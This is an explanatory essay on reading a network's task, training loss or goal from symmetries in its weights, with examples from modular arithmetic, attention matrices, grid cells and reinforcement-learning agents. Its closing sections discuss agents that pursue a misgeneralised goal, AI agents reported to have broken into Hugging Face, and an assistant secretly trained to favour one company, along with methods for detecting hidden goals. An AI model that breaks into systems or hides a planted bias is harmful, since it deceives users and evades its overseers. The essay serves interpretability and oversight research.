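Many tasks can share a symmetry, so recovering a symmetry from trained weights does not by itself identify the task. How much it narrows the possibilities depends on the symmetry.

### What a symmetry rules out

A network that combines two whole numbers from 0 to 4 into a third could be learning any of 5²⁵ tasks, because there are 25 pairs of inputs with five possible answers each. If swapping the inputs never changes the answer, ten of the pairs must have the same answers as their mirror images, which leaves 5¹⁵ possible tasks. If adding 1 to either input always adds 1 to the answer (modulo 5), the answer for 0 and 0 determines all the others, which leaves five.

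| Known symmetry | Tasks that have it |
|---|---|
| None | about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Swapping the inputs changes nothing | about 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| Shifting either input shifts the answer equally | 5 |

Commutativity rules out all but one in ten million tasks, which still leaves 30 billion. The shift symmetry leaves only tasks of the form a + b + c, where c is a constant that one correct example determines.

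A symmetry missing from correct outputs can be just as informative. If a network is correct on every pair but gives different outputs for (1, 3) and (3, 1), the task it learned cannot be commutative. A symmetry missing only from the weights is much weaker evidence, because asymmetric weights can solve a symmetric task and some input encodings hide a symmetry that the network has learned.

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition, and 34% passed their test for circular embeddings. If, for illustration, 5% of networks trained on other tasks would also pass, and addition has a prior probability of one half, then finding a circle raises the probability of addition to 87%, while finding none lowers it only to 41%.

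Tests for more abstract properties have the same weakness. Kvinge and colleagues tested whether networks learn commutativity. To rule out memorised answers, they kept one number out of training and checked whether the network gave the same answer when that number came first or second. In transformers that added modulo 100, the two answers agreed more often than independent guesses would, but far from always. Some of this agreement could come from the transformer's shared embedding. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity, though not a robust one.

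The networks showed no sign of treating the identity element as special. For example, none could reliably predict that adding 0 to an unseen number gives that number back. But addition still has an identity element, so inferring the task's structure from this result would lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Three operations on one circle

The operations x + y, (x + y)² and (x + y)³ modulo a prime are all commutative. In all three, adding h to x and subtracting h from y leaves the answer unchanged. Since Hwang and Park predict the same circular embedding for each, only the output weights can show which operation the network has learned. Modulo 5, the answers are:

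| Sum x + y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cubed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Cubing only exchanges the labels 2 and 3. No two numbers have the same cube modulo 113, the modulus in Hwang and Park's experiments, so there too cubing only relabels the sums. If a network receives the answers as arbitrary labels, learning the sums and learning their cubes are the same problem. The solutions differ only in which label belongs to which row of output weights. Telling them apart requires knowing that the label "3" stands for the number 3.

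Squaring is different because it merges answers. The sums s and −s have the same square, so the output weights for that square should respond equally to both. Writing t for x + y and w for 2πk/p, the ideal logit at one frequency is

$$\cos\big(w(t-s)\big)+\cos\big(w(t+s)\big)=2\cos(ws)\cos(wt)$$

The sine of the sum drops out, so an ideal network for computing (x + y)² would need only one output direction per frequency, compared with two in the addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Running the network with the signs of both inputs reversed can also reveal the difference, because this changes x + y but not its square.

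### Masked words and next words

Sometimes we want to know which loss a network was trained on, rather than which task it has learned. Language models provide a test because they are commonly trained in two ways. In next-word training, used for the GPT models, the model predicts each word from the words before it. In bidirectional training, used for BERT, the model predicts hidden words from the words on both sides.

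Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, looked for a trace of this difference in the attention layers. These layers give each pair of words a score that determines how much one word draws on the other. If the words have vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the score is $x_i^{T}Mx_j$, where M is the product $W_qW_k^{T}$ of two weight matrices. Many pairs of matrices give the same M, and therefore the same scores. Because of this parameter symmetry, it is better to examine M than either matrix alone.

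When word j helps to predict word i, training changes M by a multiple $\beta_{ij}$ of the matrix $x_ix_j^{T}$. If the words help to predict each other, the total change is

$$\beta_{ij}\,x_ix_j^{T}+\beta_{ji}\,x_jx_i^{T}$$

The second matrix is the transpose of the first, so the sum is symmetric if the two coefficients are equal. In next-word training, only the earlier word can help predict the later one, so only one term remains.

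This argument makes the pattern plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Saponati and colleagues assume that the two coefficients are approximately equal, and most of the result follows from that assumption. Bidirectional training usually hides 15–30% of the words. With 15% hidden, only about 15% of the terms come from pairs in which each word helps to predict the other. Next-word training can also produce both terms, in different sentences, if the two words appear in either order equally often.

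The measurements are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. Saponati and colleagues scored each matrix so that 1 means perfectly symmetric, 0 is typical of a large random matrix, and −1 means that mirrored entries are exact opposites. These are some of the median scores across layers:

| Model | Training | Symmetry score |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | bidirectional | 0.72 |
| BERT-base | bidirectional | 0.51 |
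| RoBERTa-large | bidirectional | 0.47 |
| ModernBERT-base | bidirectional | 0.18 |
| DistilGPT2 | next word | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | next word | 0.15 |
| LLaMA2-7B | next word | 0.12 |
| LLaMA3-8B | next word | 0.00 |

A cut-off of 0.22 would sort every model in their list correctly except ModernBERT-base, although a good cut-off is easy to find after seeing the scores. Saponati and colleagues also expected next-word training to make a few columns of M unusually large, but this pattern separated the models less well. BERT-tiny, a bidirectional model, showed it more strongly than GPT-2.

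Published models differ in size, data and design as well as in training. Saponati and colleagues therefore trained 12-layer models of the same design, both autoregressively and bidirectionally, on three collections of text. The scores started at zero, and bidirectional training led to more symmetric matrices on all three collections. Even in this comparison, the models differed both in which words they predicted and in which words they could use as context.

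In a next-word model, a mask blocks attention to later words, so attention runs in one direction even if the scores are symmetric. *Attention Geometry* (2026) compared three such models with about 200 million parameters each. The one with unrestricted scores needed 0.8471 bits per byte of unseen text. A model whose scores depended on a kind of distance, with no free directed part, needed 0.8621, which is less than 2% more. These results come from one training run per model, but they suggest that next-word prediction does not require very asymmetric scores, so a symmetric matrix does not prove that a model was trained bidirectionally.

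The starting weights also affect how symmetric the final weights are. When Saponati and colleagues made M symmetric at the start of bidirectional training, it lost some of its symmetry but still ended up more symmetric than after a random start. The symmetric start lowered the final loss in five of six comparisons, so a developer might well choose it for efficiency.

This test is useful as a proof of concept that the choice of loss can leave a measurable symmetry in the weights, even in models trained on ordinary text. It is rarely needed in practice, because the attention mask usually shows how a model was trained.

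### Grid cells and navigation

Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether a regular pattern reveals what a network is for. A *grid cell* is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same orientation and spacing but are shifted relative to one another.

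The leading explanation is *path integration*, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. Let g(x) be the activity of all the cells at position x. To update this activity after a step Δ without knowing x, a simple network needs one matrix per step that works everywhere:

$$g(x+\Delta)=W(\Delta)\,g(x)$$

Taking two steps in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices, so the matrices, restricted to the activity patterns that occur, form a group representation of the shifts. For a single wave along a line, g(x) is the pair (cos kx, sin kx) and W(Δ) is a rotation by kΔ, as on the clock.

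In 2018, Cueva and Wei reported that recurrent networks trained to path-integrate developed grid-like units, though the lattices were often square. Banino and colleagues found somewhat similar units in a larger network, and Sorscher and colleagues later obtained hexagonal ones. The hexagons looked like a signature of learning to navigate.

In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that the grids depended on particular design choices. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* and consider the choice of training target especially important. Sorscher and colleagues trained their networks to output the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which responds to one region, rather than coordinates. Each target was a bell curve minus a wider bell curve, although a plain bell curve fits real place cells better.

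The subtraction matters because of its Fourier transform. For two bell curves with the same total and with widths σ and 2σ, the strength of the wave with frequency k is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}-e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$$

This is zero at k = 0 and largest at k ≈ 0.96/σ, a wavelength of about 6.5σ. A plain bell curve has only the first term, which is largest at k = 0, so it does not single out any wavelength. The designers had thus put a preferred spacing into the training targets before any network learned to navigate.

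Hexagons can form without navigation. Dordek and colleagues obtained them by compressing the same kind of targets into a few non-negative patterns. However, their lattices had two orientations about 30 degrees apart, whereas those in a real module share one. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the lattices line up only when the model also has to path-integrate.

The alignment is therefore better evidence of path integration than the hexagons are. If all the lattices in a module are shifted copies of one another, a given step north always moves activity from one cell to the same other cell, wherever the animal is. A code that only had to identify positions would not be arranged this way, because the firing patterns of all the cells in the module repeat over the same displacements. Rotating some of the lattices would give more information about position.

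Dorrell and Whittington also compared the best codes under different losses when neurons are scarce. A linear loss keeps rewarding a code for further separating places that are already easy to tell apart, but their nonlinear loss does not.

| Loss | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | place cells | one module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | place cells with several active regions | several modules of grid cells |

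Within this set of models, a single aligned module suggests both path integration and a linear loss. But if there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. They can path-integrate too, since a step only moves the activity to the next cell. So a network without grid cells may still have been trained to navigate.

Dorrell and Whittington answer the objection about design choices by pointing out that a brain could happen to use exactly the settings that a model needs. They take the objection about unrealistic targets more seriously, but note that several kinds of model have since produced aligned grids, including one by Schaeffer and colleagues with several modules and a different set of losses. They think the field has largely settled on a combination of path integration, an accurate code and biological limits on activity. Both reviewers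 have developed models of this kind, so they are participants in the debate.

Schøyen et al. and Pettersen et al. found that in standard recurrent networks, units with striped patterns seem to do the path integration, and that the networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. Chu et al. explain that such a network tracks movement along two directions separately, then builds the grid from the results because the loss rewards the grid. On this account, the aligned grid is a sign that training included path integration, but it doesn't perform the path integration.

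### The agent and the coin

Levine notes that the goal an agent pursues often differs from its training reward, especially when conditions change. In the coin game experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the agent learned to go right, where the coin always was in training.

"Reach the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels equally well, and so does "go to the end farthest from the start". They differ in how the correct direction should respond to changes in the level:

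| Goal | Only the coin moves to the agent's other side | The whole level is mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | direction reverses | direction reverses |
| Go right | no change | no change |
| Go to the far end | no change | direction reverses |

The goal "reach the coin" is equivariant when the coin moves from one side to the other, while "go right" is invariant. Moving the coin therefore distinguishes "reach the coin" from the other two goals, and mirroring the level distinguishes those two from each other.

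An agent that fails on a mirrored level may lack a skill rather than have a different goal. If it was trained only on levels that lead right, it may never have learned to jump gaps towards the left. Running past a coin within easy reach is better evidence of a different goal.

All of this tests behaviour, and the same difference would be harder to read from the weights. Finding a coin detector would not be enough, because an agent that always goes right might still use the sight of a coin to predict when its reward will arrive. A pair of mirrored detectors would be more convincing evidence, one that favours moving right when the coin is on the right and one that favours moving left when it is on the left.

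Training gives the agent no reason to develop a detector for coins on its left, since the coin is never there. An agent that pursues coins and an agent that simply goes right could therefore both lack the mirrored pair of detectors. We can expect the weights to reflect the mirror symmetry only if the training levels have it, at least approximately, and in such levels simply going right would not have earned the full reward.

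### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Some differences between rewards can never show up in behaviour. Suppose that an agent receives a reward r for each step from a situation s to the next situation s′, and that each further step into the future reduces the value of a reward by a factor γ. Choose any function Φ of the situation that is zero when the game is over, and change the reward to

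$$r'(s,s')=r(s,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

When we add up the rewards over a whole game, the extra terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the ranking of strategies stays the same.

For example, let Φ be the agent's distance from the left edge. If γ is close to 1, the new reward r′ adds a bonus for almost every step to the right and a penalty for every step to the left. It looks like a reward for going right, but because r′ subtracts the accumulated bonus when the game ends, fetching the coin is still the best strategy wherever the coin is. Moving the coin would therefore not distinguish an ideal agent trained on r′ from one trained on r.

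These changes alter the reward without altering which behavior is optimal, just as parameter symmetries alter the weights without altering the function the network computes. The weights could still contain traces of the change in reward. Many agents have a second output that predicts their future reward, and for ideal agents this prediction would differ by exactly Φ(s) between the two rewards. Such a trace would be evidence about the reward used in training, but it would not show that the agents pursue different goals, since they would act the same way in every situation.

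An agent's beliefs add another ambiguity. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B, when a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability α that the condition suits A and notes when the agent switches. If it switches at α = 0.25, A suits only a quarter of cases and B suits three quarters, so the agent must give A three times as much weight per case. It may believe that A is three times as effective in the cases it suits, or it may value a cure by A three times as highly.

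If the agent's utility is known, its choices reveal its beliefs. Levine reports a theorem by Richens and Everitt that extends this to whole causal models if the agent performs well under a large family of changes to its environment. If neither the utility nor the beliefs are known, Levine writes, behaviour cannot determine both without further assumptions.

Reading the weights might supply some of those assumptions. If an agent's internal activity contained a map of the level with the coin in the wrong place, a failure to reach the coin would look more like the result of a false belief than of a different goal. A symmetry could help locate such a map, because shifting the level should shift the map too.

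### Goals with no known group

Most methods for finding out what a language model has learned to pursue don't need a symmetry group. After AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the text the agents produced while reasoning. Levine warns that new models can increasingly reason without such text. Other methods look for meaningful directions in a model's internal activity. Levine reports that Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in several chat models that predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and that adding or subtracting this direction turns refusal on or off.

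One can also compare a model before and after further training on a narrow topic. Such training could leave a trace because, in the formula of Saponati and colleagues, each step changes M by a sum of matrices built from the vectors of the training text. If the text is repetitive, the total change should be concentrated in a few directions. This comparison requires a copy of the earlier model, which an outside investigator may not have.

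Researchers can test any of these methods by training a model towards a goal they choose, then asking investigators who do not know the goal to find it. Because the researchers know the correct answer, they can count successes and false alarms. Modular addition has served much the same purpose for symmetry readings, since the researchers knew the rule before they examined the network. A harder test would be to give investigators a mixture of networks trained on sums, squared sums and unrelated tasks, with the symbols renamed, and see how many they identify.

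Unlike a search for suspicious behaviour, a symmetry reading makes a prediction about every input, so a violation can stand out even if nobody has guessed the hidden goal. Suppose an assistant is supposed to compare two companies' products fairly, but someone has trained it to favour one company. If investigators swap the companies' names throughout a question, so that each name gets the other's product facts, the recommendation should switch to the other name. An assistant that favours one name would fail this test in close cases. The symmetry group has only two elements, as in Hinton's family trees, and investigators could look for the bias in the part of the weights that changes sign when the names are swapped.

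Even this simple symmetry is only approximate, because a model learns different things about two real companies from ordinary text. If one has a long record of recalls, a fair assistant may have good reason to treat the names differently. To avoid this, the investigators would have to use invented names, but those might not trigger the planted preference.

Symmetry is even harder to use for broader goals such as "be honest" and "be helpful". These goals imply some consistency, since rewording a question shouldn't change whether the answer is true. But rewording isn't a fixed, reversible operation that applies to every sentence, and a small change of wording can change the right answer. Without a known set of transformations, there is no Fourier transform to apply and no list of irreps to look for. A method that discovers symmetries could propose candidates, but someone would still have to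 decide which of them an honest or helpful model should have.
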